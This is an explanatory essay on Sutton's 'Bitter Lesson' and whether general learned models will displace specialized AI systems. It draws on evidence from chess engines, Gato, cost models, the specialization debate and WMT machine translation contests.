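# The Bitter Lesson as a Forecast That General Learned Models Will Displace Specialized Systems

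## What the bitter lesson says

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist best known for his work on reinforcement learning (training a program by reward), used the name "the bitter lesson" for a pattern he saw in seventy years of research on artificial intelligence (AI). *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a two-page essay published on 13 March of that year, argues that researchers kept writing their own understanding of a problem into their programs, and that simpler programs using far more computation kept overtaking them.

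Sutton's essay is about how to build AI systems. How many jobs one system should do is a separate question, and Sutton made no forecast about it in the essay. Many readers have since taken the essay to predict that a few large models that can do almost anything will replace the many specialized models that companies now run for jobs such as translation, weather forecasting or driving. Whether one system should do many jobs matters to the firms that run these models, and to AI safety, because one well-known picture of safe advanced AI assumes that specialized systems will stay competitive with general ones.

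### The argument

Sutton starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. The best-known form of this trend is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He writes that most researchers have nevertheless worked as if the computation available to them were constant. If it were, they would have few ways to improve a program except to add more of their own knowledge. But over "a slightly longer time than a typical research project" much more computation becomes available, and programs that can use it to improve their performance overtake those that can't.

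Sutton names two techniques, search and learning, that seem able to keep improving without limit as computation grows. In search, a program tries out many continuations and compares where they lead. In learning, a program adjusts its internal numbers to fit data or experience. Both are general methods, meaning ways of building AI that work on many tasks and improve with more computation. For example, in learning by self-play, a program improves by playing against itself, and the same procedure works for Go, chess and many other games.

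Sutton draws four observations from this history. Researchers often try to build knowledge into their programs. This always helps in the short term, and it satisfies the researcher. In the long run the gains flatten out, and the built-in knowledge even holds back further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach of search and learning at scale. The lesson is bitter for the researchers whose favored approach lost.

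Sutton gives several reasons for the third observation. Building human knowledge into a program complicates it and makes it harder to speed up with more computation, and writing rules takes time away from improving search or learning. He also thinks that the contents of minds, such as our ideas of space and objects, are too complex to write down. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) gives a more practical explanation for the case of language. In projects such as FrameNet and PropBank, people labeled the meaning of text by hand. This was slow, expensive and inconsistent, and the results grew only in proportion to the hours worked. Statistical programs needed labeled text too, but their makers paid for it once, for training, and after that the programs ran on computation alone. On this account, the hand-built approach failed because human labor, unlike computation,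 does not get ten times cheaper every few years.

Sutton writes that relying on human knowledge and relying on computation "need not run counter to each other", though in practice they tend to. His evidence is weaker than his tone suggests, because he reviews four prominent fields in which the pattern held and does not look for fields in which it failed.

### Chess, Go, speech and vision

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 through massive, deep search on special hardware, and learning played little part. The researchers whose approach lost had tried to encode a human understanding of the game's special structure. They objected that brute force was not a general strategy and that people do not play chess that way. Deep Blue did contain chess knowledge, because its engineers and their grandmaster advisers hand-tuned the formula it used to score positions.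 The match was therefore evidence that much more search beats much more knowledge, but it did not test search without any knowledge.

Specialized engines still dominate chess in 2026. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish beat Reckless by 59 points to 41 in the engine championship that ran from January to April 2026, winning its twelfth season title in a row. Stockfish 18 searches more than 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware and scores them with a neural network that its developers made for chess.

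Within a single program, the history of that scoring step follows the pattern Sutton describes. Stockfish once scored positions with a formula that experts had built from chess concepts and tuned by testing. According to a Lichess forum post that appears to copy the project's wiki, *SF wiki exploration NNUE training outer flow*, the formula was about 250 Elo points weaker than the neural network. Elo is the rating scale of competitive chess, and a 250-point lead means the stronger side can expect to score about 81% of the available game points. In 2024, Stockfish's developers announced that they had removed the formula in version 16.1 and now relied on neural networks alone.

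Computer Go followed the same course as chess about twenty years later. Researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge or special features of the game. The winning programs combined large-scale search with a value function, an estimate of how good a position is, which they learned through self-play. Sutton does not name these programs, but the most famous is AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. That version had started from records of human games. A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone and was stronger. Players in 2026 still study with programs of this design, such as the open-source KataGo, which play only Go.

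The speech example begins with a competition that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, sponsored in the 1970s. Many entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract. Other entrants used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unobserved states that each produce sounds with certain probabilities. These statistical systems did more computation and won. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, later displaced them with even less human knowledge and much larger training sets. In 2026, many of the neural networks that transcribe speech are dedicated speech models, such as OpenAI's Whisper, but general models that accept audio can now also transcribe it.

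Early computer vision researchers programmed their systems to look for edges, generalized cylinders (solid shapes made by sweeping a cross-section along an axis), or SIFT features, which describe small patches of an image so that a program can find them again at another size or angle. Deep neural networks replaced all of these with features learned from examples. In 2026, no single kind of system handles every vision task. Small single-purpose networks read number plates and inspect parts on production lines, while general models answer open-ended questions about photographs.

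Vision also shows that the lesson needs a qualification. The networks that Sutton praises use convolution, meaning they apply the same small filter at every position in an image, so they treat a cat in the left corner the same way as a cat in the right. Convolution is an example of built-in structure (also called inductive bias), an assumption about the data that designers build into a model. Elsewhere in the essay, Sutton advises against building in symmetries, and convolution is a symmetry. The winning vision systems therefore still contained some human knowledge, though less than the losing ones. In 2020, researchers at Google moved further in Sutton's direction by showing that a network without convolution could match or beat convolutional networks if it trained on enough images.

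Stockfish's developers have recently moved the other way. In version 18 they added "Threat Inputs", which give the network direct information about which pieces are under attack. The new version gained up to 46 Elo points over version 17, but the developers also improved the search, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the new inputs. Even if most of it did, Sutton could reply that built-in knowledge always helps at first.

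### When the two lines cross

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hand-built system scores 70 out of 100 on some test in 2000 and stays there. A hand-built system is one whose competence comes mainly from rules, features or equations that people wrote. A learning method scores 30 in the same year but gains 10 points with every tenfold increase in computation, and a fixed budget buys ten times as much computation every five years.

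| Year | Computation for the same money (2000 = 1) | Hand-built system | Learning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1 | 70 | 30 |
| 2005 | 10 | 70 | 40 |
| 2010 | 100 | 70 | 50 |
| 2015 | 1,000 | 70 | 60 |
| 2020 | 10,000 | 70 | 70 |
| 2025 | 100,000 | 70 | 80 |

Ten points every five years is two points a year, so after *t* years the learning method scores 30 + 2*t*. It catches up when 30 + 2*t* = 70, which gives *t* = 20, or the year 2020.

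A researcher with a three-year grant in 2000 would be right to write rules, because the learning method would still score only 36 in 2003. If the team had used more human knowledge to start ten points higher, at 80, the learning method would have caught up in 2025, only five years later.

Other changes to the numbers matter more. The crossing would come in 2040 if the price of computation fell half as fast, or if the rule-writers added one point a year, since 70 + *t* = 30 + 2*t* gives *t* = 40. It would never come if they added two points a year, or if the learning method ran short of training data and stuck at 65. The argument therefore depends on the hand-built system levelling off and the learning method steadily improving, as much as on cheap computation. Sutton's four fields make both look plausible, but neither is guaranteed, so anyone who applies the lesson to a new task has to check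 whether they hold there.

*h1* (2026) reports a small-scale case of a general system overtaking a specialized one. On one set of theorem-proving problems, a simple loop around a general model did worse than a hand-designed workflow. When the experimenters upgraded the loop to the next version of the model, it beat the workflow by 13 solutions to 10, though they grant that the workflow would probably have improved with the new model too.

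### Methods, models and systems

Deep Blue, which played only chess, and AlphaGo, which played only Go, were specialized systems, meaning that their makers built or trained them to do one task or a narrow family of tasks. But the methods behind them were general. DeepMind's AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, is the clearest example of a general method producing specialized systems. DeepMind applied one training procedure to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and obtained a separate network for each game. In Sutton's account, the same was true of speech and vision, where the winners were statistical speech recognizers and image networks that did nothing outside their own field.

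A general model, by contrast, is a single trained model that performs many different tasks, such as a large language model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, drafts letters, writes code and plays chess. A preview version came first at chess among the ten general models in *Game Arena* (2026). None of Sutton's examples involves such a model, so the essay provides no evidence on whether general models beat specialized systems that also rely on search and learning.

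*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts the bitter lesson and draws the same distinction. It argues that as methods improve, people will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how proteins fold, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins. The first claim follows from Sutton, but the second is a separate claim about where the benefits of specialization lie and needs its own evidence.

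In chess, that evidence favors the specialists. Google conceded in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which introduced the Game Arena platform for matches between AI models, that Stockfish and AlphaZero would beat every leading general model "without a doubt". General models have improved since then, but a large gap remains. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) compares two of them, labeled SOL and GEMINI, with QUEEN, a language model trained for chess. QUEEN rated more than 600 Elo points above SOL and more than 450 above GEMINI, which corresponds to expected win rates of 97.4% and 94.6%. Each model played only 32 games, so the ratings are rough, but leads this large are unlikely to be due to chance. QUEEN was weaker than Leela Chess Zero, an engine that only plays chess.

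QUEEN also illustrates fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on data from a narrower task. Over seven rounds of chess training, its rating rose from 1782 to 2697, with one setback. Its makers call the procedure "search distillation" because the model learns to reproduce what a search finds. Distillation usually means training a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Stockfish is close to this usual case, since its developers train its compact network on more than 100 billion positions with evaluations from Leela, whose network is much larger. Fine-tuning and distillation both make it harder to separate general systems from specialized ones, because a specialist can owe much of its skill to the general model it was derived from.

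### Services and safety

Two months before Sutton's essay, the engineer Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Reframing Superintelligence*, which made specialization central to advanced AI. Drexler (2019) calls the tasks that AI systems perform for a client "services", and his examples include speech recognition, image recognition and beating Go masters, three of Sutton's four fields. Shah (2019), in a summary under the same title, defines a service more precisely as an AI system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation program fits this definition because it takes in a text, returns a translation and stops. Drexler's model, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), treats general intelligence as a property of many coordinated services, including the service of developing new services, rather than of a single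 agent with its own goals. In an earlier talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) said that "comprehensive" in CAIS plays the role that "general" plays in artificial general intelligence (AGI). He expected this arrangement to be safer because people can test services one at a time and use some to check others, and because a system with a bounded task has little use for long-range plans. He offered CAIS partly as advice and partly as a description of where AI development was already heading. A takeover by general models would count against the description, and Shah already doubted in 2019 that separate services would stay competitive.

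## How the lesson became a forecast, and how to score it

The claim that general models will replace specialized ones developed in the years after Sutton's essay, as language models began to do tasks nobody had trained them to do. People made stronger and weaker versions of the claim, and some cited Sutton for it.

### From general methods to general models

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo distinguished two approaches to building AI. In what he called the task-based approach, developers optimize a system for each task it will do. In the generalization-based approach, a system handles new tasks with little or no training on them because it applies what it learned elsewhere. He compared the task-based approach to electricity, a general technology that engineers still have to fit to each use. One of his examples of generalization was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained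 only to predict the next word of a text, and which then achieved record results on many other language tasks without any fine-tuning.

Ngo saw the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, and he did not expect generalization to win everywhere. He thought the task-based approach would achieve a lot wherever developers could gather plenty of data, including on self-driving cars. He expected generalization to matter most for jobs like running a company. A chief executive's decisions depend on the industry, the firm's culture, its competitors and the government, which is too much to simulate, and there are too few chief executives to supply the training examples. A system would have to learn the underlying skills on other tasks, as people do in childhood. Ngo's version of the forecast is therefore that general models will win where task data are scarce.

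Two years later, *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna et al., 2022) made the link to Sutton. It presented DeepMind's Gato, a single neural network that played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm. Citing Sutton's essay, the paper said that "generic models that are better at leveraging computation" had tended to overtake specialized approaches, "eventually". But Sutton had written about general methods, and the winning systems in his examples each did one job. The paper's sentence stays close to Sutton if "model" means a type of network before training, as researchers sometimes use the word. However, it appears in a paragraph about the benefits of using one network for all tasks, where the change from "methods" to "models" turns advice about how to train systems into a claim about how many to train.

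In January 2025 the AI founder Lukas Petersson applied the idea to business in an essay called "AI founders will learn the bitter lesson". He argued that AI models built on domain knowledge keep losing to those that use more computation, and *The Bitter Lesson Scale Beats Cleverness* quotes his claim that "Today's AI products show striking parallels to this pattern". These products wrap a general model in software with fixed steps, guardrails and rules for one industry, so the specialized part is written by hand. Petersson's version is therefore closer to Sutton's original than the sentence about Gato is, and it implies little about specialized models that are themselves learned, such as a weather model trained on weather records.

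In *Two Ways to Win in the Post-software Era* (2025), Singh, an investor and former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, made the broader claim that it is a trap for founders to build specialist AI tools the way they would have built subscription software ten years earlier. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) sets a similar research goal for robots and other agents. One agent should learn reusable knowledge about objects and physics and adapt it, so that developers need not train a separate model for every environment and task. The paper does not predict what companies will buy. But readers now check Sutton's essay as they would a prediction, and Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* rereads it to see which parts were prescient.

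The strong form of the forecast is that operators will switch to one of a few general models for most tasks that specialized models now do in production, and that nobody will make models specifically for those tasks any more.

### Sutton's view in 2025

In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from 26 September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Sutton that people had used his essay to justify building ever larger language models. Sutton called it "an interesting question" whether these models are a case of the bitter lesson. He said they use massive computation and can keep improving with more of it until they run out of internet text. But that text is human knowledge, and the models get better as developers put more of it in. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. If that happens, language models will be another example of a method that relied on human knowledge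 and was overtaken.

Patel objected that a language model could be the starting point for a system that learns from experience. Sutton answered that researchers could have started from human knowledge in every earlier case too, and that in practice this had always turned out badly. He speculated that this happened because people get locked into the approach they know. In a follow-up episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel still expected language models to reach AGI first, but thought the systems those models went on to build would almost certainly follow Sutton's vision.

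Sutton also doubted that current networks transfer knowledge well from one task to another. Patel cited the philosopher Toby Ord's point that MuZero, a DeepMind program, could learn many games but had to learn each one separately. Sutton replied that its developers had never tried to make one agent for all the games, and that the idea behind it was "totally general". When Patel asked whether reinforcement learning had ever shown the transfer that a general agent would need, Sutton said, "We're not seeing transfer anywhere." Taken literally, this is too strong, because some of Gato's results do show transfer. His more careful point was that nothing in the training procedure makes a network generalize well, and that when one does, it is because researchers adjusted it until it did.

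Sutton would probably not accept the forecast in its usual form, in which companies train a language model once and use it everywhere, because he thinks the world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything in advance. In his view, an agent has to learn the details of its own job and clients as it works, so copies of one general agent would come to know different things. He also described the bitter lesson as an observation about seventy years of history, not a law, and said it need not hold for the next seventy.

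### Two added premises

The forecast requires two premises beyond the bitter lesson itself. The training premise is that one model trained on many tasks performs better than separate models trained on one task each. The deployment premise is that this advantage remains after accounting for running costs, response times and the need for private data.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* describes a single policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that takes the task as one of its inputs. Let *J*(π, *g*) be the expected reward of policy π on task *g*. The developers of a general agent look for the π with the highest average *J* over all tasks, while the developers of a specialist look for the π with the highest *J* on one task. If both groups could search the same set of policies perfectly, the specialist would never do worse on its task, because its developers could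 always choose the general agent's policy. A general agent can therefore beat a specialist only when data, money or time run short and training on other tasks makes up for the shortage, so the training premise requires both conditions.

Gato's results are mixed. It scored at least half as well as an expert on more than 450 of its 604 training tasks, but the experts in its simulated tasks were specialized agents, and Gato learned by imitating recordings of them. It did at least as well as the average human on 23 Atari games. Reed and colleagues also trained a network of the same size only on 51 Atari games, and that network beat the average human on 44. They suggested that a larger Gato would do better, but they had kept it to about 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) so that it could control a robot in real time. The two premises interact here, because the need for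 quick responses limited the network's size, which left less capacity for hundreds of tasks.

To test whether Gato's broad training helped with new tasks, the team held back four tasks and fine-tuned a smaller version of Gato on a few demonstrations of each. Earlier training on all the data worked best for swinging up a pole on a cart and for a simulated assembly task. For collecting apples in a simulated 3D world, earlier training on that simulator alone was enough. For Atari boxing, a network with no earlier training seemed to do best, perhaps because the game looks so different from the rest of the data.

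The clearest success came on a real robot arm. Gato had been trained on many examples of stacking a red block on a blue one. To teach it to stack blue on green, the team fine-tuned it on 500 demonstrations, collected in less than three hours. It then succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts. Mixing in simulated demonstrations also helped Gato, which may explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. The result fits Ngo's expectation, since the new task had few examples and closely resembled tasks Gato had already been trained on.

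*Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) concluded that Gato did not yet fully benefit from shared training. The agent in *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) did better on at least one task. It is a language model that also accepts images, fine-tuned on robot manipulation, navigation, video games and user interface control. In a simulated test of picking up objects in unfamiliar rooms, it succeeded 83% of the time and outperformed a policy trained by reinforcement learning with access to the simulator's exact state. The training premise therefore holds for some tasks, but it is not yet known how many.

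The deployment premise faces different objections. In a Hacker News discussion of Petersson's essay, *AI founders will learn the bitter lesson* (2025), one commenter pointed out that no language model has enough information about a new drug still in development, because the facts are spread across several of the company's internal systems. Collecting them is usually more a people problem than a technical one. This objection also applies to a specialized model, unless the company that owns the data trains the model itself. A firm can also put its private documents in a general model's prompt, but billions of logged clicks or sensor readings won't fit. Private data should therefore protect specialists more in tasks that depend on such logs than in tasks that depend on documents.

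*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* adds that more computation is often impractical. Its main example is Stockfish, whose small network and fast search beat the much larger Leela. Another of its examples shows that objections based on running costs can become outdated. In 2025 a model with only 27 million parameters, trained for a single puzzle test called ARC-AGI-1, reportedly scored 40.3% and beat several general models, though nobody had confirmed the score at the time. OpenAI's general model o3 had done much better in December 2024, but at a reported cost of about $30,000 per puzzle. ARC Prize, which runs the test, has since verified a score of 98% for Google's general model Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 per puzzle.

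### What a shared model saves

In 2023, Matthew Barnett, who researches the economics of AI, illustrated the cost argument for general models with made-up figures. In his example, automating a task such as translation, stacking boxes or driving costs $1 trillion if developers train a new system from scratch each time. A general model costs $999 billion to build once, plus $1 billion to adapt to each task.

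In billions of dollars, *n* tasks cost 1,000*n* with separate systems and 999 + *n* with a shared model. With the shared model, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but each further task costs $1 billion, a thousandth as much. Two tasks cost $2 trillion with separate systems and $1.001 trillion with the shared model. For a hundred tasks, the figures are $100 trillion and about $1.1 trillion. Barnett concluded that automation might arrive quickly, whereas separate systems would have spread it over decades.

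More generally, let *F* be the cost of the general model, *a* the cost of adapting it to a task and *s* the cost of a separate system. The general model is cheaper when *n* is greater than *F* / (*s* − *a*). The table shows variations on his figures.

| General model, once ($ billion) | Adaptation, per task ($ billion) | Separate system, per task ($ billion) | Tasks needed before sharing is cheaper |
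|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 1 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 999 | 500 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 999 | 1 | 100 | 11 |
| 999 | 1 | 10 | 112 |
| 999 | 1 | 2 | 1,000 |
| 999 | 1 | 1 | Never |
| 999 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Never |

Even if adaptation became 500 times more expensive, sharing one general model would still pay from the second task. The argument is much more sensitive to the cost of a specialist system. If a competent specialist costs only $2 billion, the general model must be used for a thousand tasks to recover its cost, and if the specialist costs no more than the adaptation, sharing never pays. Sharing also never pays when the general model has learned nothing useful for the task, because adapting it then costs as much as starting over. Barnett's figures can't serve as evidence for the training premise, because they are based on its claim that knowledge transfers cheaply.

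The comparison changes again when a firm already has a working specialized system. Switching won't recover the money spent on that system, so the firm will compare the cost of adapting the general model with the cost of keeping what it has. The general model must then offer better results or lower operating costs to justify the switch.

It is hard for a general model to be cheaper than a specialist at high volume. Suppose a firm can build a specialist for $10 million or adapt an existing general model for $1 million, but the general model costs a tenth of a cent more per use. Adapting the general model saves $9 million upfront, which covers the extra cost of nine billion uses. A service that answers ten thousand requests a day would take more than two thousand years to use up that saving, while an advertising system that answers a billion a day would use it up in nine days.

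Barnett expected companies to cut running costs by fine-tuning a general model for their task and then compressing it. His arithmetic therefore supports sharing the cost of training, but it does not imply that a single model will handle every task.

### The case for specialization

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a 2026 paper by Yann LeCun and three colleagues, presents the fullest argument against the forecast. The argument starts from limited resources. An organism with traits for many environments rarely has the best combination for any one of them, and a firm that falls short at its main business disappears. The paper predicts the same pressure on AI, because users will drop models that cost too much or make too many mistakes in the area they care about.

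The mathematical part of the argument uses the "no free lunch" theorem, published by David Wolpert and William Macready in 1997, which implies that no algorithm does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. An algorithm can do better on some problems only by making assumptions that suit them. The paper infers that a system which devotes all its capacity to one task will typically gain more on it than a system that also has to cover unrelated tasks. Shared training can also do harm, which researchers call negative transfer, when tasks compete for the same parameters or push them in opposite directions. With Gato, for example, a network first trained only on text and images did worse on the assembly task than one with no earlier training.

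All of this is consistent with Sutton, since a system can gain from working only on proteins even if its developers need to know less about them. The paper's main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure system, which made dramatic gains by focusing on one scientific problem. The paper argues that a single AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry is highly unlikely to beat a specialist at either task.

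The best reply is that the theorem covers too many problems. Most of the problems it averages over have no pattern, while the tasks that people pay for involve the same languages, objects and physical laws. When tasks overlap this much, training on one can reduce the data needed for another, as it did for Gato's blocks, and Barnett's savings become available. The paper grants that shared training helps when tasks have a common structure. It also allows that a general system could match a protein specialist if it became specialized internally, for example by sending each query to a different subset of its parameters. But a company using such a system would still run one general model and would not need to buy a specialist, so this outcome would count as a win for general models under the forecast.

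LeCun and his co-authors also claim that human intelligence is not really general. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun and his co-authors replied that real brains never have enough of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This dispute matters for defining AGI, but it doesn't help a company decide whether to buy one model or ten, since a company's time and data are always limited.

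The argument for specialists is therefore most convincing for tasks that have plenty of data and little in common with other tasks. Even then, the paper recommends systems that first acquire generic knowledge from unlabeled data and then adapt quickly, rather than training every specialist from scratch. It also proposes measuring intelligence by the speed of that adaptation. This is close to what Barnett expected, although he started from the advantages of general models.

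### Four outcomes

The first step in scoring the forecast on a task is to identify what performs that task in production, meaning regular use by real users or operators. There are four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | What does the task in production | The forecast | Sutton's lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbed | A general model, with no model made for the task | Supported | Supported |
| Descended specialist | A model that developers made by fine-tuning or shrinking a general model | Training premise supported, full replacement not | Supported |
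| Separate specialist | A model trained by a general method on the task's own data, with no general model behind it | Contradicted | Supported |
| Hand-built system still in place | Rules, features or equations that people wrote | Contradicted | Not yet supported |

A task counts as absorbed if the operator only writes instructions for a general model or gives it documents to read. If the operator fine-tunes the model for the task, the result is a descended specialist. In chess, Stockfish is a separate specialist because even Leela, which supplied the evaluations it was trained on, plays only chess. QUEEN, a fine-tuned language model, is a descended specialist, but it has so far been used only in research.

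A general model may also pass the work to a specialized system, as when a chatbot sends a chess position to Stockfish and reports the move. Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, calls this orchestration and distinguishes it from replacement, because the specialized computation still happens outside the general model. Such a task counts under the specialized system that does the work. If operators use different kinds of system, the score includes each kind, with its share of the work where figures exist.

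The production outcome alone can mislead. A firm may keep an old system because switching is expensive, or adopt a general model because it is fashionable. The score therefore also needs a comparison of quality, and "as good as the specialist" can mean several things. Rezaee separates eight senses in which a language model might replace a specialized one, and four of them matter for every task here:

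- **Accuracy:** whether the general model makes predictions or does the work as well as the specialist.
- **Data needs:** whether it reaches that level with as few examples of the task. Gato needed only 500 demonstrations to stack blue on green, but it had already trained on some 63 million recorded episodes of other tasks.
- **Computing cost:** how much computation it needs for the same accuracy.
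- **Fitness for deployment:** whether its price, its response time and its calibration suit the job. A system is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Access to private data belongs here too.

A general model can match a specialized system on accuracy and fail on the other three criteria. Benchmark headlines usually report only accuracy, which is not enough to show that anyone should switch to the general model.

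### A deadline for the forecast

Sutton writes that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective, that built-in knowledge levels off "in the long run" and that the breakthrough "eventually" arrives. Reed and colleagues kept "eventually" when they wrote about generic models. These words are harmless in a history, because the events have already happened, but a forecast that relies on them can't be proved wrong. If a specialized system is still ahead in 2026, or even in 2036, a defender can say that the long run has not arrived. A defender can also move the boundary between general and specialized, for instance by counting every fine-tuned model as a victory for general models.

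The four outcomes set the boundary, and the scoring window runs from March 2019, when Sutton published the essay, to October 2026. The tasks come from seven areas: machine translation, language models for finance and medicine, programming and mathematics contests, prediction from tables and time series, recommendation and advertising, weather forecasting, and self-driving cars.

Seven and a half years is a reasonable test period by Sutton's own standard, since he wrote that the extra computation arrives over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project. But it is not a generous one, because computer Go took about twenty years longer than chess to follow the same course, and none of the forecasters named 2026 as a deadline. A specialized system that survives to October 2026 therefore shows only that the forecast has not yet come true for that task. The score should include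 the direction of change as well as the final position, because a task where general models went from doing none of the work in 2019 to half of it in 2026 differs from one where they made no progress.

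## Machine translation

In 2019, the large translation services ran models that could only translate. By 2026, most of the strongest translation systems were large language models or had been adapted from them. The change matters for Drexler's model as well as for the forecast, because he used translation as his example of a service that can draw on broad knowledge of the world and still be safe.

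### The dedicated models of 2019

The standard translation model of 2019 was an encoder-decoder, a neural network in two parts. Software first cuts the source sentence into words and fragments of words. The encoder turns each piece into a list of numbers that depends on the piece and on the rest of the sentence. The decoder then produces the translation one piece at a time. At each step it takes in the encoder's numbers and the pieces already written, and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. For a source sentence *x* and a translation made of pieces *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the probability of the whole translation is

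*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *x*) × … × *p*(*y*ₙ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁, *x*)

Training adjusts the parameters to raise this probability for translations that people have written. This requires parallel text, which consists of sentences paired with their human translations. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the network design that most translation models used in 2019. They trained it on 4.5 million sentence pairs for English to German and 36 million for English to French, and their larger model had about 213 million parameters. Parallel text comes from sources such as parliamentary records and multilingual websites, which are plentiful for French but almost absent for most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. To create more sentence pairs, developers used back-translation. They took untranslated text in the target language, used a model to translate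 it into the source language, and trained on the resulting pairs.

These separate, specialized models had replaced hand-written grammar rules and the later statistical systems built on tables of phrases, much as Sutton would have expected. Large language models are Transformers too, so the competition that followed was between two uses of the same general method. Dedicated models were trained on translations, while language models learned to translate as a by-product of training on all kinds of ordinary text in many languages.

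### How the WMT contest ranks systems

The main public comparison of translation systems is a yearly contest at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). The organizers release recent texts in several genres, and participants send back translations (within two weeks in 2026). The organizers also run the texts through general language models and online translation services. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) describes how professional annotators then judge the results by a method called Error Span Annotation. They mark each error as minor or major and score the passage from 0 to 100. Systems whose scores are too close to separate statistically share a rank.

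Human judgment is slow, so researchers also use automatic metrics. The best known, COMET, is a neural network that predicts the score a person would give. Many competing systems generate several candidate translations and submit the one that a metric rates highest, a technique called re-ranking. This improves the translation, but it also favors candidates that the metric overrates.

Suppose a system writes eight candidate translations whose true quality varies with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the metric's errors also have a standard deviation of 3 points. The metric's scores then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2. The highest of eight normally distributed values is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the candidate with the best score is about 6 points above the system's average, but only 3 of those points reflect better quality. A rival whose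 true quality is 4 points above that average, and which submits its first attempt, will lose the automatic ranking by 2 points but win the human ranking by 1.

In both 2024 and 2025, human judges disagreed with the automatic ranking about the top system. In 2024, the automatic ranking put Unbabel-Tower70B first in every language pair, but human judges did not. Tower chose its translations by minimum Bayes risk decoding, which scores each candidate by its average similarity to the others. It measured similarity with COMET, the metric behind the official automatic ranking, which biased the ranking in its favor. In 2025, the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned of the same bias before the human results came in. Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT led that ranking in all but one language pair, but *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*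 (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reported that people rated it considerably below the best systems.

The older metrics can also hardly tell modern translations apart. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) compared metrics with human scores for the 2025 texts, using a correlation that is 100% when two rankings agree on every pair and about zero when they agree only by chance. The best conventional metric reached 5.2% for English to Chinese and 8.6% for English to Russian. Current language models, asked to compare translations two at a time, reached about 23% and 31%.

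These figures concern single passages, and a judge's errors partly cancel out over a whole test set. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a technical report from Tencent, cites a WMT26 test of how closely automatic rankings of whole systems matched people's rankings. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.920 out of 1, and a version of COMET scored 0.862. A language model can therefore be used to judge large differences between systems, but a gap of a point or two means little.

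### What human judges preferred

The 2024 contest covered 11 language pairs. The general model Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished in the top group in 9 of them, and Tower did so in 8. Tower was a specialized system built from a general model: Unbabel, a translation company, made it by further training one of Meta's open Llama models. Most of the 28 participants used a language model in their systems, generally a fine-tuned one. Kocmi and colleagues also collected translations from four online services, but did not name any of them among the year's best performers in their main findings.

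In 2025, the organizers evaluated 60 systems on 30 language pairs, and people judged the translations for half of the pairs. The organizers picked harder texts than before and presented whole documents instead of separate sentences. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another general model, won in 14 language pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT was the best of the small open models and reached the top group in 10 pairs when compared only with them.

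The older dedicated systems did worst. The organizers mask the names of commercial services, but Dranch (2025), who co-wrote the findings, named three in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*. He reported that Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below large language models on every task. He called all three neural machine translation engines, but that label was already doubtful for DeepL, which had announced its own language model the year before.

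Professional translators' reference translations reached the top group in 7 of 11 language pairs in 2024 but only 6 of 15 in 2025. This does not prove that machines now translate better than good professionals, because different agencies supplied the references and the organizers knew that at least one set, for Hindi, was poor.

The 2026 contest should give a better comparison. According to the task description from WMT26 (2026), people will judge almost every system, with no preliminary automatic ranking. Annotators will compare translations with one another, and the organizers planned to sample weaker systems less and less as results accumulate. Translations must also follow instructions, such as keeping to a glossary or a formal tone. But the organizers planned to include fewer proprietary models, so the contest may be less informative about the largest general models. The conference meets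 in November 2026, a month after the forecast's scoring window closes.

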